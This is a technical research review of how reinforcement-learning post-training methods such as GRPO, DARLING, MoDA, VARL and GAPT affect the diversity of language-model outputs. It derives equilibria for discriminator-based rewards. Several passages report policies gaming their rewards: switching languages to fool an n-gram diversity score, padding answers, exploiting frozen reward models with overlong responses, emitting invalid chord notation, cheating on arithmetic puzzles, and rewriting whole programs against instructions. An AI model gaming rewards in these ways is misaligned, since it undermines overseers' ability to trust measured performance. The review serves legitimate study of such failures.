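GRPO divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so tiny differences in reward can have a large effect. DARLING leaves out this division, which also affects diversity. Without the division, ordinary GRPO gave 2.28 distinct answers on the 8B model and DARLING gave 5.49. With the division, DARLING gave only 3.35. The set-level reward increased diversity in both cases, but much more when training did not magnify small reward gaps. Multiplying quality by distinctness was less important, since adding them gave 5.23.

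*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a third method, MoDA, in which the policy answers each prompt six times, with system prompts from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". A response's diversity reward is its distance in meaning from the nearest of the other five. If five answers are identical and one is different, the five copies get no diversity reward, whereas an average distance would give them some because of the different answer. The paper's title comes from a test in which the model named 40 different shades of blue in 100 answers after training, compared with 18 before.

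MoDA gives this reward only to answers that pass a quality threshold. The threshold for each prompt depends on a frozen reward model's scores for five answers from the original policy. On held-out open-ended prompts, MoDA raised the average embedding distance between Qwen3-8B's answers from 0.13 to 0.48, compared with 0.27 for DivPO and at most 0.20 for DARLING. But when the task was to suggest ideas for future scientific papers, the distance rose only from 0.16 to 0.18.

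Different roles are also different prompts. If the policy always gave the same answer for a given role, but a different one for each role, the six answers would vary even though there was no diversity within any role. MoDA's scores therefore measure something slightly different from the variety in repeated answers to the same prompt. The role prompts alone do not explain the gain, since the trained model's embedding diversity was 77% higher than the original model's with the same prompts.

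### Can superficial variety raise the score?

A policy can score well on a crude set-level measure without offering new ideas. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing their classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other response. The 8B model then gave 3.59 distinct answers, compared with 5.49 with the classifier. In maths, the policy often switched languages or remarked on how hard the problem was. Its average pass@1 was 22.5%, below GRPO's 23.4%.

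Judging meaning makes this kind of gaming harder but does not prevent it. In one example, a user asked for one shop to buy a leather wallet from, with no explanation. Before DARLING training, the 70B Llama model answered "Amazon" four times. Afterward, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a long justification despite the request. Li and colleagues regard the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because they give different reasons, but someone choosing a shop would probably count them as one suggestion.

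The NoveltyBench result is also not fully independent of the training reward, because Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human annotations as the benchmark's classifier. Both classifiers might therefore misjudge the same responses.

Maths is a better test because a program verifies the answers. With Qwen3-4B-Base, average pass@128 on four competition benchmarks was 50.2% before training, 53.4% after GRPO and 61.0% after DARLING. Pass@1 was also higher after DARLING (26.9%) than after GRPO (23.4%). Switching languages or padding answers would not solve more problems, so at least some of the added variety was useful.

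MoDA needed several safeguards against reward gaming. Besides the quality threshold, it penalizes excessive length, answering in the wrong language and mentioning the role. Rewarding diversity alone produced more varied answers than any other version, but accuracy with the role prompts collapsed. Adding the quality and diversity scores together without a threshold worked only moderately well at a low diversity weight, and higher weights reduced accuracy.

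Even with the safeguards, MoDA may have made answers too diverse when Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering. The average distance between answers to the same prompt reached 0.91. If distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, their similarity was about 0.09, below the 0.1–0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found between random answers to different requests. The two studies may have used different embeddings, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but MoDA's NoveltyBench quality score also fell in this setting, from 4.90 to 3.39.

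A MoDA version of GLM-4-9B began its answers with needless preambles. The researchers traced these to a quality reward model that favours long responses, rather than to the diversity reward.

GAN discriminators compare generated batches with real ones, so they can penalize too much variety as well as too little. DARLING and MoDA lack this protection because they have no set of human answers for comparison. Among responses of equal quality, they always give more reward to the more distinct ones.

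### What the remedies reveal about the cause

GRPO reduced the 8B model's distinct answers from 5.28 to 2.08 while its reward model stayed frozen. No opponent was learning, so GAN-style cycling cannot explain the loss. DARLING kept diversity at about its original level using the same reward model and a fixed classifier. In the MoDA experiments, too, training the six roles for quality alone left less variety than the role prompts had produced before training, whereas adding the distance reward increased it. Diversity can therefore be lost in this way, and the loss prevented, without an adversarial game.

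Like a discriminator that keeps learning, these methods lower a response's score when the policy repeats it. DARLING's classifier never changes, but it compares each response with seven others from the current policy, so repetition lowers the reward immediately. The results do not show that a policy can stay diverse without a reward that falls with repetition.

A diversity signal can come from a single response. One version of DivPO measures a response's rarity by the probability the policy assigns to it. On the persona task, this version did as well as the one that counted words when trained on a fixed collection of responses (46% against 45%), but worse when trained on fresh samples (46% against 54%). Inverse probability scaling uses the same principle, while MARA relies on the KL penalty to discourage repetition.

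A score for one output at a time can therefore preserve diversity if it includes the policy's current probability for that output. But like MARA, it can miss a joke that the policy repeats in different wordings.

DARLING's success does not show whether GRPO lost diversity because of small reward gaps or because training drifted towards common answers. A set-level reward changes the target distribution, so it could restore diversity in either case. The persona task is better evidence about the cause because every valid answer had the same reward. DPO on fresh samples still reduced the number of different values from about 1,100 to 850, while more than doubling the number of valid answers. Differences in reward between valid answers cannot explain that loss, so the training process is the likely cause.

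## What should adversarial refresh do to diversity in theory?

Developers can refresh a reward model, meaning retrain it on the policy's latest outputs, with either preference labels or anchor data. In theory, only refresh with anchor data discourages the policy from repeating itself. With preference labels, both responses in a pair usually come from the policy, and a person or another model chooses the better one. With anchor data, one response comes from the policy and the other from a person or a teacher model. The reward model learns to score the human or teacher response higher, as a GAN discriminator does with real data.

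### Refresh with preference labels

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes a typical procedure in which developers repeat the whole RLHF process several times, collecting new preferences each time. The paper's own experiments use a much larger reward model in place of human annotators. New labels can correct mistakes about quality, but they add no penalty for repetition, because the best-fitting reward gaps between responses do not depend on how often the policy gives each one.

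Suppose the reference model tells two jokes equally often and produces a meaningless string once in a million responses. People's preferences correspond to rewards of 1.1 and 1.0 for the jokes and 0 for the string, but the reward model mistakenly gives the string a reward of 3. At β = 0.01, the target distribution is almost entirely the string. Accurate new labels remove this exploit, but the target then makes the first joke 22,000 times as likely as the second. The policy's answers are better but still narrow, because reward sharpening is unchanged.

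If the 0.1 gap between the jokes were an error, new labels might not reveal it. The policy favors the first joke by 22,000 to 1, so 10,000 comparisons between pairs of its responses would include the second joke about once. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping older comparisons in the training data.

Repeated refresh can also make sharpening worse if developers replace the reference model with the latest policy after each round. If the reward stays the same and each round is fully optimised, k rounds have the same effect as one round with β/k. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.1 between two outputs multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one by 2.7 after one round and by 148 after five.

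Juneja and colleagues train a generator to write subtly wrong reasoning steps, using correctness labels from a program instead of preferences. Once the reward model detects one type of error, the generator gets no reward for it and has to find another. Repetition itself isn't penalized, so the generator could repeat an undetected error indefinitely and keep getting the full reward.

Preference labels could discourage repetition if annotators saw many of the policy's responses together and marked down repeats, such as a joke they had already read. The labels would then depend on a set of responses, as the scores in DARLING and MoDA do.

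### Refresh with anchor data

Let τ be the distribution of the anchor data. The ideal discriminator score from Ma and colleagues is then log(τ(y)/π(y)), plus a constant. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log ratio is

Σ π(y)·log(τ(y)/π(y)) = −KL(π‖τ).

If the discriminator returns to its optimum after every small policy update, the policy follows the gradient that reduces the reverse KL divergence from the anchor data. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) gives the same result for AIRL, an adversarial method that trains an agent to copy an expert's actions. The divergence is zero only when the policy π equals the anchor distribution τ, so an ideal refresh would give the policy all the diversity of the anchor data.

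Adding a KL penalty towards the reference model changes the objective to −KL(π‖τ) − β·KL(π‖π_ref). The best policy, which is also the equilibrium, is

π(y) ∝ τ(y)^(1/(1+β))·π_ref(y)^(β/(1+β)),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". This is a weighted geometric average of the two distributions. At β = 0.01, the anchor data have 99% of the weight.

Unlike a KL penalty alone, anchor data can restore an answer that the reference model has almost lost. Suppose people tell each of two jokes half the time, but the reference model produces the second only 0.1% of the time. At β = 0.01, the equilibrium probability of that joke is 48%. The policy still has to sample the joke before reinforcement learning can raise its probability directly. With eight responses to the prompt per update, the joke would first appear after about 125 updates on average.

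If developers add a task reward R to the discriminator's score, the same derivation gives

π(y) ∝ τ(y)^(1/(1+β))·π_ref(y)^(β/(1+β))·exp(R(y)/(1+β)).

Ordinary RLHF divides reward gaps by β, whereas this objective divides them by 1 + β. At β = 0.01, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring output by 22,000 in ordinary RLHF but only by 1.10 here. If people and the reference model both tell two jokes equally often, and one joke scores 0.1 higher, the policy tells that joke 52% of the time. If a wrong calculation scores 5 points below the right one, its odds relative to the right one still fall by a factor of 141.

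These numbers depend on the weight w of the discriminator's score, because the objective divides reward gaps by w + β. If w is 0.05, the gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 5.3. Much of the sharpening should therefore remain when developers make the discriminator's score a small addition to a large task reward.

The discriminator's score acts as a second KL penalty, which pulls the policy towards the anchor data. An ordinary KL penalty with β = 1.01 would reduce sharpening just as much, but it would hold the policy close to the reference model and preserve that model's gaps. Developers can't directly calculate a penalty towards human writing, because nobody knows the probability that people would write a given response, but a discriminator can estimate the penalty from samples.

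### Rewards based on the discriminator's probability

The reverse KL result applies when the reward is the discriminator's raw score. VARL, the method of Damani and colleagues, uses the discriminator's probability D that an output is a human demonstration. A response that fails the task's check earns 0, and one that passes earns g(D), where g is a function that the developer chooses. The expected reward is therefore

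α·A,

where α is the share of responses that pass and A is the average of g(D) over those responses.

Damani and colleagues proved that, with an ideal discriminator, A is an f-divergence between the policy and the demonstrations, up to its sign and a constant. An f-divergence averages some function of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities, and both directions of KL belong to this family. They considered four choices of g. In the table, M is the equal mixture of the policy and the demonstrations:

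| g(D) | Possible rewards | Divergence in A | Divergence that small policy steps reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(D/(1 − D)) | Any number | Reverse KL | Reverse KL |
| −log(1 − D) | Above 0, no upper limit | KL(π‖M) | Jensen–Shannon |
| √(D/(1 − D)) | Above 0, no upper limit | Squared Hellinger | Squared Hellinger |
| D | Between 0 and 1 | Vincze–Le Cam | KL(τ‖M) |

The last column comes from a separate calculation, not the VARL paper. A policy update treats D as fixed, although changing the policy also changes the best D, so the update can follow the gradient of a different divergence from the one in A. With g(D) = D, small steps reduce KL(τ‖M), a softened forward KL. In all four cases, the divergence is zero only when the policy matches the demonstrations.

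Damani and colleagues chose g(D) = D because it is always positive and never exceeds 1. With the first function in the table, a correct response that the policy gives twice as often as people do would earn log(1/2), or −0.69, so the policy would do better by giving a wrong answer, which earns 0. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) adds the second function, −log(1 − D), to a task reward for generating chords.

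A bounded reward also gives the policy less incentive to restore missing answers. If people give each of two answers half the time but the policy gives one of them only 1% of the time, the rare answer's reward is higher than the other's by 0.64 with g(D) = D and by 4.6 with the first function.

VARL's discriminator can compare selected features instead of full texts. If the features describe a story's plot and tone, two wordings of the same story count as repetition. This could address the weakness of MARA, which equalises the probabilities of individual texts. But the discriminator can't preserve variety that the features leave out.

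### How refresh can recreate GAN cycling

The results so far assume that the discriminator keeps up with the policy. Metz and colleagues expected GANs to cycle or converge depending on how fast the two networks change, and a simplified, unpublished calculation shows how the same could happen with refresh. The calculation assumes two possible answers, A and B, and an ideal discriminator trained only on the anchor data and the current policy's outputs. It also assumes that the policy fully optimises the discriminator's score, with a KL penalty, before each refresh.

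Let ℓ be the policy's log-odds, log(π(A)/π(B)), and let ℓ_τ and ℓ_ref be the log-odds under the anchor data and the reference model. The discriminator scores A above B by ℓ_τ − ℓ. By the formula for the RLHF target, the policy's next log-odds are

ℓ_next = ℓ_ref + (ℓ_τ − ℓ)/β.

Suppose the anchor data and the reference model both give A and B equally often, but the policy starts at 60% A and 40% B. Its probabilities then change as follows:

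| Refreshes | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60/40 | 60/40 | 60/40 |
| 1 | 2/98 | 40/60 | 45/55 |
| 2 | Nearly 100/0 | 60/40 | 53/47 |
| 3 | Nearly 0/100 | 40/60 | 49/51 |

Each refresh multiplies the distance from the equilibrium, measured in log-odds, by −1/β. The policy therefore settles at 50/50 if β is above 1, swings between 60/40 and 40/60 if β is exactly 1, and swings further with each refresh if β is below 1. At β = 0.1, refresh turns a mild imbalance into almost complete collapse, even though the anchor data and the reference model are both balanced. Using D as the reward, as VARL does, lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.25 in this example, but common values of β are still far below the threshold.

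Smaller policy steps remove the problem. If the policy moves only a fraction w of the way to its best response, in log-odds, it settles when w is below 2β/(1 + β). This limit is 18% at β = 0.1 and 2% at β = 0.01. At β = 0.1, a policy that moves a tenth of the way goes from 60/40 to 49/51 after one refresh and then settles at 50/50. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues update their discriminator after every batch, so their policy takes only a small step between refreshes. Refreshing the reward model once after a long training run is much riskier.

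Training the discriminator on past outputs also helps. Ma and colleagues describe a student model whose errors switch from made-up answers to unhelpful refusals. A discriminator that trains only on new outputs then gets little evidence about made-up answers, although the student could return to them. Their method therefore keeps some older comparisons in each batch, and VARL has a similar memory.

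Suppose the discriminator in the two-answer example gives equal weight to every policy so far, with β = 0.1. The policy still swings to 2/98 and then to nearly 100/0, but the swings shrink, and it reaches 49/51 after nine refreshes. If half the policy outputs in each batch always come from the current policy and half from a long, balanced history, the threshold for β falls only from 1 to 0.5. Older outputs also bias the discriminator's estimates for the current policy, but Ma and colleagues proved that adding them makes the estimated scores more accurate if the reduction in noise outweighs this bias.

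### Self-play

A published method has a similar update rule. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced SPIN, in which one language model is both policy and discriminator. At each iteration, the new model learns to distinguish the anchor responses from the previous model's responses. Its score for a response is β times the log ratio between its own probability and the previous model's. (Chen and colleagues call this coefficient λ in their theory.) They proved that, if each iteration reaches its optimum,

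π_next(y) ∝ π(y)·(τ(y)/π(y))^(1/β).

SPIN penalizes divergence from the previous policy rather than from a fixed reference model, so each iteration multiplies the policy's distance from τ by 1 − 1/β. The policy converges to τ if β is above 0.5, and reaches it in one iteration if β = 1. At β = 0.1, it would overshoot τ by nine times its starting distance, going from 60/40 to about 3/97.

Chen and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.1 for most of training, but each iteration made only two passes through the data at a low learning rate, so the policy may have moved much less than this. They recommended a larger coefficient near the end to make training more stable, and raised it to 5 in the final iteration.

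*Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) proposed two ways to stabilise SPIN. The first takes the rejected responses from a mixture of past policies, as in the example with a long memory. The second adds a KL penalty towards the base model, which replaces the previous policy in SPIN's update with a geometric average of that policy and the base model. If the previous policy has weight a in this average, the two-answer example settles when β is above 1/(1 + a). The penalty keeps the equilibrium closer to the base model, but it also raises this threshold, which makes overshooting more likely when β is small.

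Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, identified another possible source of instability in SPIN, whose loss depends only on the gap between the scores of an anchor response and a generated one. If the two responses are identical, the gap is zero for every model, so the loss provides no training signal. SPACE instead classifies each response separately as real or generated, and its ideal update takes the model directly to τ.

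The argument is strongest when the anchor data and the policy both have only one answer to a prompt. If the two distributions match but contain several answers, most pairs still contain different responses. Chen and colleagues proved that the matching policy then minimises SPIN's loss. With their logistic loss, a policy that gives the answers in different proportions has a higher loss, so SPIN can still correct it, although the signal near the equilibrium may be small compared with sampling noise.

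Juneja and colleagues recognise that their generator and reward model could cycle, and add a KL penalty and an entropy bonus for both. They argue that training then converges steadily to a single equilibrium if each update also takes the previous gradient into account. The penalty and bonus make each player's own objective concave, but if the players' rewards do not sum to zero, these two terms must also be strong enough to outweigh the players' effects on each other. The argument also concerns probabilities, not network weights, and they do not claim that their training finds the equilibrium.

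### Limits of the policy and the discriminator

Even without cycling, a policy that cannot represent the anchor distribution may drop some of its modes, because reverse KL penalises omissions only lightly. Ye and colleagues illustrated this with a teacher distribution that had several peaks over the numbers 0 to 9 and a student that could represent only one peak. Supervised training spread the student's probability over all the numbers, while adversarial training concentrated it on the part of the teacher's distribution that the student could match.

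*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) treats this behaviour as an advantage. If some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a policy that averages the two will hit it. The paper prefers reverse KL because minimizing it leads the policy to settle on a subset of the demonstrated behaviours. It groups the Jensen–Shannon divergence with forward KL as covering all modes, whereas *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* describes it as more mode-seeking than forward KL. The two descriptions are compatible if Jensen–Shannon lies between forward and reverse KL.

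The discriminator's limits matter even if the policy can represent any distribution. Arora and colleagues showed that a discriminator of limited size can fail to detect missing modes. They also proved that a finite sample from a continuous bell curve has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of log 2 from the curve itself, the largest possible value, so an unlimited discriminator can memorise the sample and treat every other point as fake. With anchor data, an unlimited discriminator would reward the policy for copying the recorded responses and penalise equally good new ones.

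Arora and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a discriminator of limited size will generalise from its sample only if it has more training examples than weights. Language-model discriminators have far fewer. For bug fixing, Damani and colleagues used a discriminator with about 7 billion weights and 22,000 training examples. Pretrained networks often generalise well with far fewer examples than such theorems require, but the theory does not guarantee that this discriminator estimates the true ratio between human and policy probabilities.

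### Few or narrow anchor responses

The formula for the ideal score uses τ(y) for a particular prompt, but Ye et al. and Damani et al. each had only one anchor response per prompt. Suppose a policy picks one joke for each prompt at random from the human distribution, then gives that joke every time it receives the prompt. Across many prompts, its prompt-joke pairs look just like the human ones. A discriminator that scores one pair at a time could detect the repetition only if it retained information about the policy's earlier answers to the same prompt.

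This policy matches human cross-input diversity but has no per-input diversity. It is an extreme case because a neural network would struggle to learn an arbitrary joke for every prompt and usually treats similar prompts alike. But one human response per prompt gives no direct evidence of how much answers to that prompt should vary. A discriminator that compares several responses could measure this variety, but developers would need several human responses to the same prompt to show it how much variety is right.

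Refresh can also reduce diversity if the anchor data are narrow. If answer A makes up 95% of the anchor data and the reference model gives A and B equally often, A has a probability of 94% at equilibrium when β = 0.1. An answer that never appears in the anchor distribution has a probability of zero at equilibrium, however common it is under the reference model. In practice, a discriminator trained on a finite sample may also treat a rare human answer as if people never gave it.

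Chen and colleagues' anchor dataset, UltraChat200k, contains dialogues produced with OpenAI's Turbo models, although they describe the data as human-annotated. Hamilton found that stories from one such model, gpt-3.5-turbo, repeated the same topics and names across prompts. A policy that matched such data perfectly would reproduce that model's patterns, even if its reference model produced more varied text.

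## What have experiments with co-trained reward models found?

Researchers trained discriminators alongside text generators years before RLHF became standard. SeqGAN (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) trained its generator by reinforcement learning, with the discriminator's score as the reward. Several similar text GANs followed, and their sentences often looked better than those of ordinary language models.

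Caccia et al. (2018) showed in *Language GANs Falling Short* why such comparisons were misleading. Lowering the sampling temperature makes a language model's sentences better but less varied, so a GAN could look better just because it had lost variety. When they varied every model's temperature and compared both quality and diversity, ordinary models trained to predict the next token beat the GANs across the whole range.

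Post-training now starts from models that already write fluently, so those results don't settle what a co-trained discriminator would do today. Temperature can still confound the comparison. If a new method gives more variety but lower quality than its control, raising the control's temperature might have had the same effect. If the method improves both variety and quality, temperature is an unlikely explanation.

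### Stories that resemble human ones

Damani and colleagues tested VARL on story writing. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 25,000 highly rated stories posted on Reddit in reply to writing prompts, then trained it with reinforcement learning. A generated story received a reward of 1 if a language-model judge preferred it to the human story for the same prompt, and 0 otherwise. The judge did not change during training, so it is comparable to a frozen reward model. The control, RLVR, used this reward alone, while VARL multiplied it by the discriminator's estimated probability that a person wrote the story.

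VARL's discriminator trained alone for 20 steps before the policy started to learn. After that, Damani and colleagues trained it only when its accuracy on the latest stories fell below 80%, so that it would not get too far ahead of the policy. In each batch, half of the generated stories were recent and half were sampled at random from all earlier ones. Of the generated stories, the researchers gave it only those that had beaten the human one, because the others received no reward regardless of style.

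For the final evaluation, a different judge, GPT-5.5, compared the stories with human ones. VARL raised the share of stories that the judge preferred from 2% to 22%, and RLVR scored slightly higher than VARL. To measure variety, Damani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 200 stories from each model on 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing, each with 3–10 possible values. They then calculated the average entropy across features and the total variation distance between each model's labels and those of human stories.

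RLVR's stories had the lowest entropy of any method and were the farthest from the human stories. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, so their distance from human stories on tone alone was at least 0.4. About 30% of RLVR's stories were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. VARL kept more variety and stayed closer to the human mixture of tones and styles.

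Two other controls help separate the effects of the judge and the discriminator. Fine-tuning on human stories, without reinforcement learning, lowered the win rate and made the stories' features less human-like, partly because the stories lost coherence and became repetitive. Training with the discriminator's reward alone kept the stories close to human ones but improved the win rate only slightly. VARL's gain in quality therefore came mainly from the judge, while the discriminator limited how much diversity the stories lost as the policy learned to raise the judge's scores.

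VARL's outputs were more varied than RLVR's but had a slightly lower win rate, so sampling RLVR at a higher temperature might have a similar effect. A higher temperature would probably not give a model that writes mostly ominous stories a human mixture of tones, but Damani and colleagues sampled every model at 0.8 and did not test this.

The VARL experiments tested whether a KL penalty could replace the discriminator. Raising RLVR's penalty coefficient β from 0 to 0.001 and then 0.01 made its stories more human-like but reduced its win rate, and even at 0.01 the stories were less human-like than VARL's. These penalties are weak, since at β = 0.01 one extra point of reward offsets the penalty for a KL divergence of 100. The penalty also pulled the policy towards the fine-tuned model, whose stories were less human-like than the original Llama model's. A stronger penalty or a better reference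 model might therefore have narrowed the gap with VARL.

### What the story measure leaves out

The feature entropy seems to measure only variety across prompts, since the evaluation used 200 stories and the test set has 200 prompts, which suggests one story per prompt. A policy that generated the same story every time for a given prompt could score as well as one that generated a new story each time. The discriminator also had little chance to detect such repetition during training, because the policy generated eight stories for each prompt but a discriminator batch included only one of them, chosen at random, and the one human story for that prompt.

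Averaging the entropy of separate features also hides how they combine. Suppose one model writes only ominous horror stories and whimsical comedies, half of each, while another writes all four combinations of those tones and genres equally often. Both have one bit of entropy for tone and one for genre, although the second writes twice as many kinds of story. One of the 15 features is coherence, so a model can also raise its entropy by making some stories incoherent. The distance to human stories partly corrects for this, because it penalises a model that is incoherent more often than people are.

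The evaluation also overlapped with the training signal. The discriminator read short descriptions of each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, and several of the 15 evaluation features cover the same qualities. This overlap does not invalidate the result, since matching those qualities was the aim, but the result provides little evidence about variety in anything the descriptions left out.

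In the version whose discriminator read full stories, story length swung widely as a result, and the stories also earned a lower reward from the judge. This version had the same store of older outputs and 80% rule as the main version, so those safeguards were not enough to prevent the swings when the discriminator could use a clue as simple as length.

Imitating human data does not always increase variety. In a separate experiment on fixing bugs in Python programs, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% with edits about as small as human ones. RLVR was about as accurate but often rewrote whole programs, despite instructions not to. VARL's discriminator discouraged such rewrites because people seldom fix bugs that way. A policy that makes small edits may well produce fewer kinds of program than one that rewrites freely, although most programmers would prefer the small edits.

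### Chords for live music

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* gives the clearest evidence that adding a co-trained discriminator can preserve diversity. Its method, GAPT, trains a small transformer to accompany a melody with chords in real time, without access to upcoming notes. The model first trains on existing songs, then on reinforcement learning that rewards chords that fit the melody. The networks that score the fit stay fixed, so the model can earn high rewards by repeating a few simple chords that fit almost any melody.

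GAPT adds a discriminator that compares the policy's chord sequences with those in real songs. For the first 200 policy updates, the researchers updated the discriminator once every five. After that, they updated it only when its average reward to the policy had been above 1.0 over the last three policy updates. The reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the probability the discriminator gives that a sequence is real. A reward of 1.0 corresponds to a D of about 63%, so in this second stage the discriminator was trained only when it was rating the policy's sequences as probably real. It was updated 40 times in the first stage and 27 times during the remaining 800 policy updates.

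The researchers measured harmony as the share of the time that the melody's note belonged to the current chord. For diversity, they used the Vendi score of the chord sequences that each model played for a set of melodies. They tested the models on songs held back from the training datasets and on Wikifonia, a collection that the chord models had not trained on:

| Model | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, Wikifonia | Diversity, Wikifonia |
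|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| PPO, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| PPO with discriminator (GAPT) | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| GRPO, no discriminator | 0.459 | 16.9 | 0.443 | 7.0 |
| GRPO with discriminator | 0.478 | 26.6 | 0.461 | 11.6 |
| Human chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

On the test songs, the discriminator prevented about two-thirds of the diversity loss with PPO and more than three-quarters with GRPO. On Wikifonia, it prevented only 39% of the loss with PPO. But before reinforcement learning, the model produced more varied chords there than humans did, probably because many of its chords did not fit. GAPT's final diversity was close to the human level on both datasets.

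This is a good experiment for several reasons. The control without a discriminator had the same KL penalty (β = 0.001) and entropy bonus as GAPT, so neither explains the difference. Harmony improved along with diversity, which makes temperature an unlikely explanation. When the researchers repeated the PPO runs with three random seeds, average diversity on the test songs was 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it, a gap several times the spread between seeds.

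Like VARL's entropy, the diversity score compares outputs for different inputs, so it does not show whether GAPT would vary its accompaniment if a musician played the same melody twice. The score is also computed from chord embeddings produced by one of the networks that supplied the harmony reward. An independent measure would have been better, although the control trained on the same reward and still scored much lower.

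GAPT's discriminator saw only the chords. In another version, it also saw the melody, like a discriminator that reads both a prompt and its response. Diversity on the test songs fell from 26.6 to 23.5, and harmony from 0.497 to 0.467. The researchers suspect that the discriminator memorised particular pairs of melody and chords. If so, language models could have the same problem when each prompt has only one human response, because the discriminator could learn to recognise that response instead of what human responses have in common.

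Doubling the discriminator's weight also left diversity on the test songs about the same, at 26.3, and reduced harmony to 0.456. This would be expected if the policy's diversity was already close to that of real songs, because the discriminator would then not reward more diversity.

The discriminator did not prevent every exploit, however. GAPT also penalized the policy for breaking simple rules, such as ending the music too early or repeating a chord more than four times. When the researchers removed these penalties but kept the discriminator, the policy produced sequences that were not valid chord notation. Real songs contain no such sequences, so an ideal discriminator would have rejected them. GAPT adds its rewards, which may have let a high score for harmony offset a low score for realism. Damani and colleagues found a similar weakness in VARL. When they added its two rewards instead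 of multiplying them, the policy could still gain reward by cheating on arithmetic puzzles.

### The study with musicians

Twelve experienced musicians played with three systems in varying order, without knowing which was which. The systems were the model before reinforcement learning, GAPT, and an earlier method called ReaLchords, which uses reinforcement learning without a discriminator. GAPT had the highest average rating for how well its chords matched, how quickly it adapted, and how much control the musicians felt they had. Its advantage over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and control. One musician complained that ReaLchords "keeps giving me the same two chords".

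The recordings from these sessions had diversity scores of 12.5 for the model before reinforcement learning, 9.8 for ReaLchords and 11.8 for GAPT. Harmony scores were similar for all three (0.45–0.47). The order is the same as in the simulations, but the study does not isolate the discriminator's effect, because ReaLchords also lacked GAPT's entropy bonus and was trained on one dataset instead of three. The sessions did not include the version of GAPT without a discriminator, which would have been the right control.

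### Learning from a stronger model's answers

In VARL and GAPT, the discriminator supplements a task reward. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues used it as the only reward in Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). GAD trains a smaller student model to imitate GPT-5-Chat from about 200,000 of its responses. Both the student and the discriminator first train on these responses for one epoch. The discriminator then updates on every batch, with no rule limiting its updates.

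Of the studies covered here, only Ye and colleagues compare a co-trained discriminator with a frozen one. The student learned to exploit the frozen discriminator, which they describe as producing unusually long responses. They report no measure of diversity, so it is unclear whether the student lost more kinds of answer with the frozen discriminator. The two discriminators also had different training data, with the frozen one trained on the outputs of a single fixed student and the co-trained one on those of many successive students.

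GAD improved response quality. With GPT-4o as the judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student trained with GAD scored 52.1, compared with 50.6 after supervised fine-tuning on the same responses and 51.7 for the teacher. But the GAD student did not reproduce the teacher's distribution. Its responses averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher and 319 for the fine-tuned student. In theory, a policy that reaches equilibrium with an ideal discriminator has all the diversity of its anchor data. This student did not match even the teacher's average length, so the theory is weak evidence of how varied its answers were.

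The paper tested modes only in its toy experiment, where the adversarial student left out some of the teacher's peaks. The student could represent only one peak, so it had to leave some out or put probability between them. A large language model is much less limited, so the test shows which error GAD tends to produce when the student must make one, but not how often that error would occur in practice.

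Experiments with other variations of GAD also did not measure diversity, but they show how GAD differs from an image GAN. Doubling the discriminator's relative size greatly increased the number of modes in one of the GAN experiments by Metz and colleagues. In GAD, replacing a 3-billion-parameter discriminator with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered the 3-billion-parameter student's score from 48.9 to 47.8. Skipping the discriminator's initial training lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's score from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below that of supervised fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues concluded that the discriminator and student need to be well matched.

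GAD also scored higher with the Bradley–Terry loss (48.9), which compares a teacher response with a student response, than with the original GAN's loss (47.9), which classifies each response separately. Huang and colleagues used a loss of the same paired form to recover lost modes in a GAN, but GAD's one-point gain is in quality and may not involve modes.

### Keeping old outputs

Training a discriminator partly on old outputs can make its training more stable. Ma and colleagues tested this in GAD by changing only the discriminator's batches. They drew half of each batch from a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, enough to cover the last 16 steps. The batch size stayed the same, so the discriminator got no more training than in ordinary GAD. The student still learned only from its own new responses.

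The experiments used two students, from the Qwen and Llama families, and three language models judged the responses on four sets of prompts. The version with old outputs scored higher than GAD in all 24 comparisons, with an average gain of 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the student and the judge. The comparisons are not independent, because they share prompts and reference answers, but each student had three pairs of training runs, which makes it less likely that the gain came from a lucky run.

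Ma and colleagues also recorded how often the discriminator preferred the teacher's response to a new response from the current student. In GAD, this accuracy fell below 50%, the level of chance, at six of 748 updates. With old outputs, it did so once. At those updates, the discriminator preferred the student's responses more often than the teacher's, which could happen just after the student found something the discriminator had not yet learned to reject. The lower count with old outputs fits the theory that they reduce overshooting, but the figures come from one run of each version, and Ma and colleagues note that the student was changing as well as the discriminator.

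Averaged over the whole run, ordinary GAD's discriminator picked the teacher's response 89% of the time, and the discriminator in the version with old outputs picked it slightly more often. Both rates would have been 50% if the students had matched the teacher. Together with the difference in length that Ye and colleagues found, this shows that neither student spent much of its training near the equilibrium at which it would be guaranteed to have the diversity of the anchor data.

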